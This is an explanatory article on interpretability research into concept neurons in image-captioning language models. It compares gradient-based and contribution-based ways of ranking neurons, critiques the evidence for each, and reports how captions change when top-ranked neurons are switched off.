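# Ablating and Amplifying Concept Neurons in Language Models That Caption Images

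## How a text model is made to describe pictures

A language model trained only on text can write captions for photographs if a second network converts each photograph into vectors that the language model can take as input. Researchers have found individual units in such models, called neurons, that seem to be associated with particular things in the picture, such as horses or water. They test this link by switching neurons off and reading the new caption.

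In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, the founding study of this method, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) had a model caption a photograph from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes with captions by people. The model's caption was "a dog with a cat". They ranked the model's neurons by how much each contributed to the caption's first noun, then switched off more and more of them, starting from the top. With 100 off, the caption became "a lion and a zebra". With 800 off it was "a tiger and a tiger", and with 3,200 off it was just "a tiger", according to the *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*. Those 3,200 were about 0.7% of the language model's 458,752 such neurons. Switching off as many as 6,400 randomly chosen neurons in the same layers did not change the caption.

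This result is slightly odd because the caption is still decent English and still names an animal, but the wrong one. The missing neurons may have carried the concept of a dog, or they may have carried some finer detail that separates a dog from a tiger, so that the model fell back on a neighbouring guess without it. A more basic question is how a neuron that developed on text can respond to a photograph at all. The answer depends on how the picture gets into the model.

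### From photograph to caption

The model in the founding study is LiMBeR-BEIT. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, built it by joining two existing networks with a single layer of new weights. On one side stands BEIT, an image encoder, which is a network that turns pictures into vectors. On the other stands GPT-J, a text-generating transformer with six billion parameters and 28 layers. (A transformer passes a sequence of vectors, one for each word or word piece, through a stack of layers. The word pieces are called tokens.)

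The photograph is first resized to 224 by 224 pixels and divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels square. BEIT produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 196 patches. The new layer then multiplies every vector by the same learned matrix to produce vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size GPT-J uses for its own word vectors. This sequence of 196 vectors is the image prompt. It has the same format as GPT-J's input for 196 words of text, but the vectors need not match any actual words.

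The phrase "A picture of" follows the image prompt, adding three tokens and bringing the input to 199 vectors. GPT-J then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The founding study used greedy decoding, which adds the most probable token to the input and repeats the process until the caption is complete. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so the same picture always yields the same caption, and any change after an intervention comes from the intervention. However, the caption is an imprecise measure of how much an intervention changes the probabilities. An intervention can halve the probability of "dog" without changing the caption if "dog" is still the most probable token, while a tiny change in probability can replace the word if two candidates are nearly tied.

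Merullo and colleagues trained only the joining layer, which has about 4.2 million weights. They trained it for 15,000 steps on Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned images from the web. They kept BEIT and GPT-J frozen, meaning that neither network's weights changed.

LiMBeR-BEIT is a clean case because its image encoder, unlike most in captioning systems, was trained without language. CLIP, the most common choice, learned by matching images to captions, so a neuron's link between pictures of horses and the word "horse" could come from CLIP's training. BEIT learned by predicting the contents of masked parts of images, with no captions or labels. GPT-J learned only from text, so if one of its neurons responds to a picture of a horse and makes the word "horse" more likely in the caption, that neuron's weights were still learned without pictures. The joining layer did learn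 from captions, by adjusting the image vectors until GPT-J produced the right words. It could find inputs that activated mechanisms already present in GPT-J, but it could not create new ones there.

Earlier work had found comparable units in networks trained on images. Bau and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, identified units in image generators whose removal deleted objects from the generated scene. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to words for it. CLIP was trained on images and text together, whereas LiMBeR-BEIT's image encoder and language model were trained separately.

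The BEIT version is a clean case but a mediocre captioner. Schwettmann and colleagues are generous in describing its captions on COCO as on par with those of the CLIP version. Merullo and colleagues report that BEIT scores 22.3 and CLIP 54.9 on CIDEr-D, a measure that rewards the words that human captioners used. The gap is smaller on a looser measure of fit between caption and image, at 63.6 against 76.2. They also ran some 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal through the models and counted how often the caption named the right one. The BEIT version did so for 13% of the photographs, the CLIP version for 59%, and a version with an untrained encoder for 0.4%.

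When the BEIT version misnamed an animal, it tended to name a close relative of the right one. On a scale of taxonomic closeness where 1 means the same animal, its mistakes averaged 0.8, the same as CLIP's. Merullo and colleagues concluded that BEIT passes on coarse visual properties, such as fur or flippers, far better than exact categories. This model often swaps one animal for a similar one even with every neuron switched on, so the change from dog to tiger is weak evidence that the missing neurons stood for dogs in particular, unless it is compared with the random control.

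Captions have another weakness as evidence. Once GPT-J has written "the beach", it may well mention a sandcastle, even if the picture has none, because sandcastles follow beaches in text. Merullo and colleagues call this runoff. This is why the founding study based its ranking of neurons on the first noun of the caption, when there is little earlier text to influence the model.

### What a neuron adds

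At each position in the input, GPT-J keeps a running sum of vectors, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for its value at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. Then

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention part, which copies information from earlier positions, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward part (also called the MLP), which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score for every possible next token, called a logit. A standard function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities.

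The neurons are in the feed-forward part, which computes

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_{\text{out}}^{\ell}\,\mathrm{GELU}\!\left(W_{\text{in}}^{\ell}\,h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

The first matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, turns the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream into 16,384. GELU then leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Each of the 16,384 results is the activation of one neuron. The second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, converts these activations back into 4,096 numbers so that the layer can add the result to the residual stream.

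It helps to write that last step neuron by neuron. If $A_i^k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ at position $i$, and $w^k$ is the part of $W_{\text{out}}$ that belongs to that neuron, then

$$m_i = \sum_{k=1}^{16384} A_i^k\, w^k$$

So a neuron's whole contribution is one number times one vector. The vector was fixed when GPT-J finished training on text, so it is the same whether the input is a photograph or a page of a novel. The input changes only the number, which determines how much of the vector gets added.

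This makes experiments on neurons easy to set up. Replacing an activation with zero removes exactly one vector from the sum, and raising the activation adds more of the same vector. Researchers can also get a first idea of what a neuron is for by multiplying its fixed vector by the vocabulary matrix to see which tokens it favours. For neuron 2019 in layer 14, these include "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Neuron 9058 in layer 12 favours "swimming", "fishes" and "water", and Schwettmann and colleagues found that it is most active on the parts of pictures that contain water.

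The formula gives a neuron's immediate output exactly, but the effect on the caption is less direct. A neuron that is active on the patch with the horse adds its vector to the residual stream at that patch, while the caption is generated at later positions, after "A picture of". The vector can affect the caption only if attention in some later layer carries it, or something computed from it, to the position where the next word is due. Later feed-forward layers also take the altered sum as input, so their outputs may change too. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that in models of this kind each position can draw only on earlier ones, so what the model computes at the image positions depends on the image alone and not on the text that follows.

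### Whether the image prompt is already made of words

A simpler explanation is that the joining layer does the translating. If it learned to turn an image patch showing a horse into something very close to GPT-J's vector for the word "horse", GPT-J would be completing a list of words, as it always does. A neuron that fires for "horse" in text would then fire here for the same reason, and the language model would not be processing anything specific to pictures.

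Schwettmann and colleagues checked. For 1,000 COCO images, they took the vectors of the image prompt and looked up the five tokens in GPT-J's input vocabulary whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction. They did the same for 1,000 random vectors. Then they scored the resulting words against the images with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to rate how well a text fits a picture. (Their scores are apparently on a different scale from those of Merullo and colleagues, so the two sets don't compare.)

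| Text scored against the image | CLIPScore |
|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 |
| Tokens nearest to the image prompt | 19.17 |
| The model's own captions | 23.62 |
| Nouns from human captions | 27.89 |

The words nearest to the image prompts match the image no better than those nearest to random vectors, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two distributions. BERTScore, which compares the words with human captions instead of with the image, was also nearly identical for image prompts (0.3291) and random vectors (0.3286). For example, one picture shows a snowboarder on a snowy slope, and the tokens nearest to one of its patches are "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Yet GPT-J captioned the same picture "A person jumping on the ice", which is mostly right apart from the ice, so information about the image clearly reached the model. Schwettmann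 and colleagues concluded that translation from image to language happens inside the transformer.

I would split that conclusion in two.

For this model, the test supports well the narrower claim that these image vectors are not close to the right words in the input vocabulary. It can't establish the broader claim that the vectors carry nothing language-like until GPT-J has processed them, because it used only one way of reading a vector. Later studies have tried several others.

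The first of them seemed to support the broader claim. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used a similar design, with a trained linear layer between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen Gemma 2 language model. They read the image vectors with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. These had been trained on the language model's text activations, so they work well only on vectors that resemble text. On image vectors they worked poorly in the early layers, and the match with language features settled only around layer 18 of 26. The logit lens, which reads a vector at any layer through the model's output vocabulary, gives similar results. In an example from *Encoded but Unused*, it finds nothing useful in the vectors for a plate in early layers, then "plate",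 "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. But the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, as Venhoff and colleagues note, because only late layers represent information in terms of the output vocabulary.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the opposite conclusion. It compared image vectors with the vectors that words have partway through a language model, after the model has processed them in a sentence. Across 15 models and all the layers studied, an automatic judge found that 68% of image vectors had a nearest match that made sense for the picture. The figure was 32% when image vectors were compared with the input vocabulary, as in the 2023 test, and 24% with the logit lens. The judge was fairly lenient, since it accepted words for things elsewhere in the picture, but it applied the same standard to all three methods. The result also held for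 DINOv2, an image encoder that, like BEIT, was trained without text. In a separate check, it held when a single linear layer connected the image encoder to the language model.

Even the 2023 method works better on other models. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked up the nearest input tokens in LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen models and recovered the names of objects in the picture, but only about 60% of the image vectors carried anything specific to the image. The results also depend a good deal on the language model. Krojer and colleagues got sensible words this way for 34 to 62% of image vectors with OLMo, but for less than 20% with Qwen2. The null result for GPT-J may therefore reflect GPT-J's input vocabulary as much as the image prompt.

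Two further studies found early agreement between images and words without looking up neighbours. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) started from the vector for a word in Gemma 3 and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until it produced a similar vector. When they did this at layer 1, a separate model could recognise more than half of the resulting animals, though it was told it was looking at an animal. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) combined the weights of the attention heads that a model uses to read printed words into a single matrix. Applied to image vectors, the matrix produced fitting words from the very start of the language model. By editing along the same directions, they also got one model to describe an ant as an iPod. This edit matters more than another good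 readout because it shows that the model's description depends on the information the matrix extracts.

None of these five teams worked with BEIT and GPT-J, so the broader claim could still be true of the original model, but it seems unlikely to hold in general. Krojer and colleagues also offer a possible explanation for the conflict. In their models, image vectors at the input most resemble text vectors from the middle of the network, often from layer 8 or 16, and are much less similar to the word vectors at the input. If the same is true of GPT-J, looking up the nearest input words was bound to fail. It would also mean that the neurons between layers 5 and 10, where Schwettmann and colleagues found most of their top-ranked neurons, were receiving roughly the kind of vector they had already learned to respond to from text.

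## How neurons tied to a concept are found

Switching off (ablating) each of GPT-J's neurons in turn and rerunning the model would show directly which ones a caption depends on, but this takes 458,752 runs for one word of one caption. Researchers therefore rank the neurons using an estimate that takes less computation, then ablate only the highest-ranked ones. Which neurons they find depends heavily on the estimate, since two well-known ones, applied to the same model, lead to neurons near opposite ends of the network.

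### A score from the gradient

Suppose the model is about to write "horse", and let $y_c$ be the logit of that word. Neuron $k$ has the activation $A_p^k$ at image patch $p$. If the picture and everything else that feeds into the model stay the same, $y_c$ is a function of that one number. Ablation moves the number from its current value to zero, and the logit drops by $y_c(A_p^k) - y_c(0)$. A straight line, drawn with the slope at the current value, approximates this drop:

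$$y_c(A_p^k) - y_c(0) \;\approx\; A_p^k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_p^k}$$

The right-hand side is the attribution score of Schwettmann and colleagues. It is large when the neuron is strongly active and the word's logit is sensitive to it. A very active neuron that does not affect the logit for "horse" scores near zero, and so does a relevant neuron that is inactive on this picture. One backward pass, the computation normally used to train a network, gives the slope for every neuron at every patch. This yields about 90 million scores per picture with little more computation than generating the word requires.

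The linear estimate is exact only if the logit changes in proportion to the activation as the activation falls to zero. In a transformer it usually doesn't, because later layers apply nonlinear operations (GELU, softmax and normalisation) to the altered sum. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic. Adding up the scores of many neurons is even rougher, because it assumes that removing one neuron has the same effect whether or not the others are present.

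The definition is also slightly ambiguous. The published formula uses the neuron's "pre-activation output", which suggests the value that goes into GELU rather than the one that comes out. GELU maps zero to zero, so both versions estimate the effect of the same ablation. They nearly agree for strongly active neurons, differing by about 1% at an input of 3. The gap is 29% at an input of 1, and the two versions have opposite signs at an input of −1. The top of the ranking should therefore be much the same either way, but the order among weakly active neurons is less certain.

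Because a neuron's contribution is its activation times a fixed output vector $w^k$, the score splits into two factors:

$$A_p^k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_p^k} \;=\; A_p^k\left(w^k\cdot\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial m_p}\right)$$

The bracket measures how far the output vector points in the direction that would raise the word's logit if a small vector in that direction were added at patch $p$. This direction depends on everything the later layers do with the addition before the model produces the caption.

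### Reading the output vector as words

A neuron with a high score probably helps to produce the word, but the score doesn't show what the neuron contributes. Schwettmann and colleagues took the top 100 neurons for each image, multiplied their output vectors by the vocabulary matrix and listed the ten tokens with the highest results. Like the logit lens, this method is least reliable in early layers, where most of these neurons are, but many of them still decode to something recognisable. The top tokens for neuron 4923 in layer 5, for example, include "birds", "cages", "species", "breeding" and "insects".

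Some high-ranking neurons can't sensibly be tied to one concept. Neuron 15864 in layer 9 decodes to fragments such as "lihood", "/**" and "Advertisements". The *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* gives scores for seven photographs, and this neuron is among the 20 highest entries for five of them. The other top neurons for those five decode to subjects as different as tennis, food and rivers. A neuron that ranks high whatever the picture shows may well still matter for writing captions.

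To remove such cases, Schwettmann and colleagues kept a neuron only if at least seven of its ten tokens were English dictionary words of three letters or more. About half of the top neurons passed. The filter is crude because it checks whether the tokens are words, but not whether they relate to the picture or to each other. Neuron 3561 in layer 9, whose tokens include "mix", "critically", "gulf" and "mechanically", could pass. The filter also discards neurons that may have a real function that the output vocabulary can't express.

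Schwettmann and colleagues separately tested whether the surviving words fit the picture. On 1,000 COCO images, the words had a CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when each image was paired with another image's neurons. BERTScore, measured against human captions, was 0.3848 for the right neurons and 0.3627 for the shuffled ones. The model's own captions had a CLIPScore of 23.62, only slightly above the neurons' score, but this comparison favors the neurons because the figure for each image apparently comes from its best-scoring neuron alone. The shuffled pairs had the same advantage, so the modest gap of 1.7 points between the right and shuffled neurons is the more trustworthy result.

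### How much one neuron is worth

The scores themselves are small. These are seven of the 20 highest entries for the first photograph in the supplement:

| Neuron | Patch | Some of its top tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, 15772 | 119 | animals, embryos, kittens | 0.0214 |
| Layer 5, 4923 | 119 | birds, cages, species | 0.0145 |
| Layer 7, 12134 | 119 | aircraft, flight, airplanes | 0.0113 |
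| Layer 8, 2012 | 105 | whales, turtles, birds | 0.0081 |
| Layer 8, 2012 | 119 | whales, turtles, birds | 0.0062 |
| Layer 5, 4923 | 105 | birds, cages, species | 0.0055 |
| Layer 5, 4923 | 118 | birds, cages, species | 0.0050 |

If the scores are in logits, as the formula implies, they can be converted into changes in a word's odds. Lowering one word's logit by $d$, with all other logits unchanged, multiplies its odds by $e^{-d}$. For the top entry, $e^{-0.0214}$ is about 0.979, so removing that neuron should lower the odds by about 2%. All 20 entries sum to 0.1547, and $e^{-0.1547}$ is about 0.857, so removing them all should lower the odds by about 14%. A word with a probability of 50% would then fall to about 46%. Ablation experiments remove hundreds of neurons at a time because a drop that small would change the caption only if another word was already almost as likely.

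Each entry refers to one neuron at one patch, so a neuron can appear more than once, and the 20 entries cover only 17 neurons. Neuron 4923 appears three times, with a total of 0.0250, which is more than the top entry. A ranking by neuron would therefore put it first, at least on the entries listed. The difference between ranking by entry and by neuron matters for ablation because switching a neuron off across the whole picture removes its contribution at every patch.

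The repeated patches are also close together in the picture. If the patches are numbered row by row through the 14 by 14 grid, patch 105 is directly above patch 119 and patch 118 is directly to the left of 119. Fifteen of the 20 entries are for patch 119 alone. For another photograph, whose top neurons decode mostly to words about cars and driving, 19 of the 20 entries are for a single patch. The words vary more than the patches do, and the first photograph's list includes aircraft, boats, islands and satellites as well as animals. Many neurons with loosely related vocabularies therefore contributed to the word in the caption.

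### A score from the last position

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers*, proposed a score that needs no gradient. They start from the residual stream at the last position of the input, where the model computes the next word. Since the stream is a sum, multiplying it by $v_c$, the row of the vocabulary matrix for word $c$, gives a sum as well:

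$$y_c \;\approx\; \sum_{\ell}\sum_{k} A_{\text{last}}^{\ell,k}\,(w^{\ell,k}\cdot v_c)\;+\;\sum_{\ell} a_{\text{last}}^{\ell}\cdot v_c\;+\;h_{\text{last}}^{0}\cdot v_c$$

The first part comes from the neurons, the second from attention and the third from the input vector itself. Each neuron supplies exactly one term of the first part, and this term is its contribution score:

$$s^{k,c} = A_{\text{last}}^{k}\,(w^k\cdot v_c)$$

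The logit equation is approximate because Pan and colleagues leave out the normalisation that the model applies before the vocabulary matrix. For the same reason, one can't use the method in the example above to convert their scores into odds.

Like the gradient score, the contribution score multiplies a neuron's activation by a comparison between the neuron's output vector and another vector. Schwettmann and colleagues compare the output vector with the gradient at an image patch, while Pan and colleagues compare it with the word's own vocabulary vector. Unlike the gradient score, the contribution score counts only what a neuron adds directly to the word's logit and leaves out any effect it has through later layers.

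Pan and colleagues compared the two scores on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, three captioning systems from 2023. They used 1,000 photographs from SBU Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from Flickr, and scored the neurons for every noun in each caption. They also added a simple baseline that takes the neurons with the highest activation at the last position. For the top ten neurons per noun, BERTScore measured how similar the decoded tokens were to the noun:

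| Model | Highest activation | Gradient score | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.236 | 0.652 | 0.794 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.626 | 0.339 | 0.726 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 0.360 | 0.620 | 0.730 |

The contribution score performs best on all three models. For the word "church" in LLaVA's caption of a snowy church, the neuron with the highest contribution score decodes to "church", "Church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", while the gradient method's top neuron decodes to "dex", "igung", "nomin" and "pill".

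Part of this advantage follows from how the contribution score is defined. Decoding a neuron means ranking all tokens by $w^k\cdot v$, and the contribution score contains that same product for the word in question. A neuron with a high score for "church" will therefore tend to have "church" near the top of its decoded list, so testing whether the list resembles "church" largely repeats the criterion that selected the neuron. The gradient score doesn't contain this product. It can rank a neuron highly because later layers turn its output into evidence for a church, even if the neuron's own vector decodes to nonsense or to something else in the scene. In mPLUG-Owl2, one of the gradient method's top neurons for "church" decodes to "snow" and "ice". The comparison shows that the contribution score finds more legible neurons, but it can't show that the caption depends on them more.

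There are other reasons for caution about the table. On InstructBLIP, the activation baseline does much better than the gradient score on BERTScore, but slightly worse on two other similarity measures, and its top neuron for the church decodes to emoticons. BERTScore may not be suited to comparing a single word with a list of ten tokens. Some of the published examples are also wrong. The appendix lists neurons from layers 34 to 39 for InstructBLIP, whose language model has only 32 layers. For mPLUG-Owl2, the same five neurons appear twice with identical scores but decode to "grass" words in one place and "man" words in the other, which is impossible for fixed vectors. The averages may still be right, since copying mistakes in a table of examples would not affect them.

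A later comparison found a much smaller gap. In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran both scores on LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA, and kept only neurons that passed a legibility filter like the one from 2023. BERTScore was 0.533 for the gradient score and 0.549 for the contribution score. On Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images, it was 0.527 and 0.530. The models and the number of neurons also differed from the earlier comparison, so the filter may not explain the whole change. But a smaller gap would be expected if the contribution score's main advantage was that it avoided illegible neurons.

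### Early layers or late ones

The top neurons in GPT-J were mostly in layers 5 to 10 of 28, but Pan and colleagues found theirs mainly in the higher layers of all three models. Much of this disagreement arises because the two teams examined different parts of the input.

The gradient score at image patches is biased against late layers. A neuron's contribution at a patch reaches the last position only through attention in the layers above it, and fewer of these remain towards the top of the network. The final layer has none above it, so the gradient for an image patch there is exactly zero. The contribution score at the last position is biased towards late layers, because a late neuron can add its vector almost directly to the logits. An early neuron at that position works mostly through the layers above it, and the score doesn't count these indirect effects. Wang and colleagues measured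 activations while the model was writing its caption and also found few neurons in early layers and a peak in the higher ones.

But position can't be the whole explanation. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, applied both scores to MiniGPT-4, another captioning system, and averaged them over the image positions. The gradient score still ranked neurons in earlier layers highest, and the contribution score's top neurons were still heavily concentrated in the final layer. The comparison vector must therefore matter as well. A neuron scores well against a word's vocabulary vector only if its output already has the form of the output vocabulary, and representations take that form in late layers.

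This result also shows why one shouldn't apply the contribution score at image positions. The score's derivation holds only at the last position, where the model predicts the next word. A final-layer neuron at an image patch cannot affect the caption, however well its vector matches the word. Sato and Takagi's version of the score therefore selected many neurons that could not have influenced what MiniGPT-4 wrote.

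Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used neither score. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on 23,000 images with descriptions and, for each of its 352,256 neurons, examined the 50 examples that activated it most. They classed a neuron as multimodal to the extent that these examples activated it strongly on both image patches and words. Such neurons were most common in the high layers, while neurons that responded only to images or only to text were more common in the early and middle layers. Responding to images or text is different from contributing to a word, and a neuron can do either without the other, so where the concept neurons are depends on how they are defined.

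### Whether the neurons respond to one thing

A neuron could rank high for "horse" because it responds to horses or because it responds to nearly everything. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The researchers first compared each neuron's activity with the hand-drawn object outlines in COCO. A neuron's 196 activations over the patches form a coarse map of where in the picture it is active. They enlarged this map to the size of the image, kept the most active 5% and measured its overlap with the object using intersection over union, which is the area two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. In all 12 object categories tested, the top neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. In eight example pictures, the average map of the top neurons had overlaps between 0.13 and 0.68.

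The low values may be less damaging than they look. If the 5% refers to each image separately, the map always covers a twentieth of the image. For an object that fills a fifth of the image, the overlap then can't exceed 0.25, even if every active point is on the object. Because the absolute values depend heavily on the object's size, the comparison with random neurons matters more.

A neuron whose activity overlaps with the horse in a picture may respond to the main object of any picture. The other test checks for this. Schwettmann and colleagues chose ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they took the 20 legible neurons that most often ranked among the top 100 across 200 training images. On new images of all ten classes, each group of neurons was most active on its own class. This is fairly strong evidence that the neurons don't simply respond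 to any main object, because the test images weren't used to choose them. It is weaker evidence that they respond to narrow concepts, because the ten classes were deliberately diverse. A neuron for large four-legged animals could be mistaken for a horse neuron if no other class contained such animals.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the same neurons ranked highest when the input changed. For each of 12 common nouns, such as "cat" and "beach", they used five pictures that showed the thing and counted how many of the top 100 neurons were common to all five. With the contribution score, the share was above 20% in LLaVA and mostly above 40% in InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. With the gradient score, it was mostly below 10% in LLaVA, below 30% in InstructBLIP and below 20% in mPLUG-Owl2. They also shuffled the order of the image patches, and more of the top neurons stayed the same with the contribution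 score than with the gradient score.

Some of that stability is built into the score, because the factor $w^k\cdot v_c$ depends only on the neuron and the word and so is the same for every picture that leads the model to write "cat". Only the activation can vary, whereas both factors of the gradient score can change from one picture to the next. The shuffling test is also limited because Pan and colleagues counted only nouns that appeared in the caption both before and after the shuffle, which leaves out the cases where the model no longer named the object.

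Pan and colleagues' test of specificity is even less informative. They compared each top neuron's contribution score for related words, which were the neuron's own top decoded tokens, with its score for random words. The averages for LLaVA were 3.549 and 0.018. Any active neuron would score higher for its own top tokens than for random words, whether or not it had anything to do with the picture.

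The heatmaps are better evidence. Pan and colleagues chose neurons by their activity at the last position, where the model is writing, and then mapped the same neurons' activity over the image patches. In LLaVA, the neurons for "hat" were mostly active on the hat and those for "man" on the man. The contribution score doesn't use the image patches, so it doesn't guarantee this match. However, these are selected examples, and such maps were possible only for LLaVA.

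Xu and colleagues surveyed LLaVA-1.5's neurons and could categorize only about 31% of them with a probability above 80%. About 5.5% of all neurons were multimodal, 5.4% visual, 14.2% textual and 5.7% unresponsive to either images or text. When a neuron responded to both images and words, the two usually matched. For example, one neuron was active on pictures of doughnuts and on the word.

Short labels still describe these neurons poorly. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write an explanation of a neuron from its top examples, then used automatic tools to predict from that explanation alone how active the neuron would be on other examples. For multimodal neurons, the predictions had an average correlation of only 0.235 with the real activity, so they accounted for roughly 6% of its variation. This was partly due to limits in the tools. The one for images, for instance, could only mark a region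 as active or inactive. Even so, a convenient label like "the horse neuron" leaves most of the neuron's behaviour unexplained.

### Starting from the picture

Both scores start from a word in the caption and work back to the neurons. In 2025, two teams instead removed the object from the picture and checked which neurons' activations changed.

Sato and Takagi used two filters in sequence. First, they erased an object from a photograph with inpainting, which fills the gap to match its surroundings, and ran MiniGPT-4 on both versions. They kept a neuron as a candidate if its activation at any image position was higher with the object than without it by more than a set threshold. They then computed activation times gradient for the object's name, as in the 2023 method, and discarded candidates that scored too low. The remaining neurons respond to the object and help to produce its name. Most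 were in the middle to later layers.

To evaluate the selection, they added random noise to the chosen neurons at the image positions and checked two things: whether the object's name disappeared from the caption, and whether the model could still name other objects in other pictures. These are the averages over 90 samples, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Selection method | Target name suppressed | Other names retained |
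|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.746 | 0.374 |
| Contribution score | 0.372 | 0.735 |
| Two-stage filter | 0.771 | 0.696 |

Selecting neurons by gradient score alone suppresses the target almost as well as the two-stage filter, but disturbing those neurons also damages the rest of the caption. For one photograph of a bear, the model produced a long run of the letter R. When the neurons from the two-stage filter were disturbed instead, the caption replaced the bear with "a large, dark-haired man" on the same rocks. This is probably because the gradient score also selects neurons that matter for every caption, like neuron 15864 in GPT-J. Such neurons stay about as active when the object is removed, so the first filter drops them.

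The contribution score's poor result is weak evidence about the original method, because Sato and Takagi applied it at image positions. The comparison also favored the two-stage filter, because its thresholds were set by hand for each sample and all samples met its conditions. MiniGPT-4 had to name the object in the original picture and stop naming it once the object was removed.

Wang and colleagues extended the idea from single neurons to groups. For each of 80 COCO categories, they generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose attention shows which parts of a picture belong to which word of the prompt. They replaced the concept's patches with noise inside the image encoder and had the model caption each picture with and without the noise. For every neuron, they averaged the activation over all the words of each caption and took the difference between the two averages.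 They then listed the 100 neurons with the largest differences for each picture.

Wang and colleagues then scored how strongly each neuron belongs to a concept. They multiplied the share of the concept's pictures in which the neuron made the list by the typical size of its difference, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. They kept the top fifth, an average of 601 neurons per concept in LLaVA-NeXT (0.17% of the neurons they studied) and 847 in Janus-Pro (0.26%). One neuron can belong to several concepts.

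Because the method compares activations rather than the logit of one token, it also works for names of several tokens, such as "fire hydrant". The 2023 and 2024 methods can use only the first token of such a name. The groups also matched object outlines better than neurons chosen by either older score. For a chair in one picture, the overlap was 0.52, against 0.34 for the gradient score and 0.31 for the contribution score. The comparison is slightly uneven because Wang and colleagues weighted their own neurons by degree of membership and the others equally.

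The groups of neurons overlap for related concepts. Two kinds of animal, for example, had similar rankings of neurons, while unrelated concepts did not. Switching off the neurons for "dog" will therefore also remove much of what the model uses for other animals. If the caption then stops mentioning a dog, the cause may be this broader damage rather than the loss of anything specific to dogs.

Scoring a group still doesn't measure how its neurons work together, because each neuron gets its degree of membership separately. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang object more broadly that existing rankings tend to score neurons in isolation and overlook the pathways that shape a neuron's effect, which vary with the task. This objection applies fully to activation differences and the contribution score, since neither accounts for what later layers do with a neuron's output. It applies less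 to the gradient score, which follows the pathways the model uses for a given picture and prompt, though only as a linear estimate and for one word at a time.

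## What captions say when the neurons are switched off

An attribution score only predicts what would happen if a neuron were switched off. Schwettmann and colleagues tested this prediction on the photographs in COCO's validation set. For each photograph, they had the model write a caption and ranked GPT-J's neurons by their score for the caption's first noun. They switched off the top 50 neurons and ran the model again on the same photograph, then kept doubling the number of neurons up to 6,400. At each step they recorded the new caption and the probability of the original noun. They repeated the procedure with legible neurons only (those whose decoded tokens are mostly English words) and with random neurons from the same layers.

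With the top 6,400 neurons off, the noun's probability was 80% lower on average. With 6,400 random neurons off, it was largely unchanged.

The top 6,400 neurons are about 1.4% of GPT-J's total, and the top 50, the smallest set switched off, are about 0.01%. None of the reported caption changes comes from switching off a single neuron. The attribution scores are so small that one neuron would rarely be enough to change a caption.

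The number 50 may be too high. The published rankings can list a neuron several times, so the top 20 entries for one photograph of water cover only 14 neurons. If Schwettmann and colleagues counted entries instead of neurons, "50 off" could mean about 35 neurons.

Schwettmann and colleagues also don't give the value that replaced each activation, either in the paper and its supplement or on their project page. It was probably zero, since the attribution score estimates the effect of setting an activation to zero. The publications list of MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where most of the team worked, links to the paper and the project page but not to any code.

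They also don't specify where they switched the neurons off, and this matters more. If they did so only at the image patches, the fall in probability reflects what the neurons did with the picture. If they did so at every position, the neurons were also off while GPT-J was generating the caption. A neuron that decodes to "dogs" may help the model write about dogs whether the information comes from a picture or from text, so losing it at the last position could lower the probability of "dog" even if the model had processed the picture normally. The 80% figure would then combine the two effects, and we couldn't tell how much each contributed.

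### How the captions change

The *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* lists the captions for eight photographs at every step. These are some of them, with all top-ranked neurons off, whether legible or not:

| Original caption | 50 off | 400 off | 6,400 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog with a cat | a dog and a cat | a lion and a lioness | a tiger |
| the facade of the cathedral | the facade of the church | the exterior of the church | the exterior |
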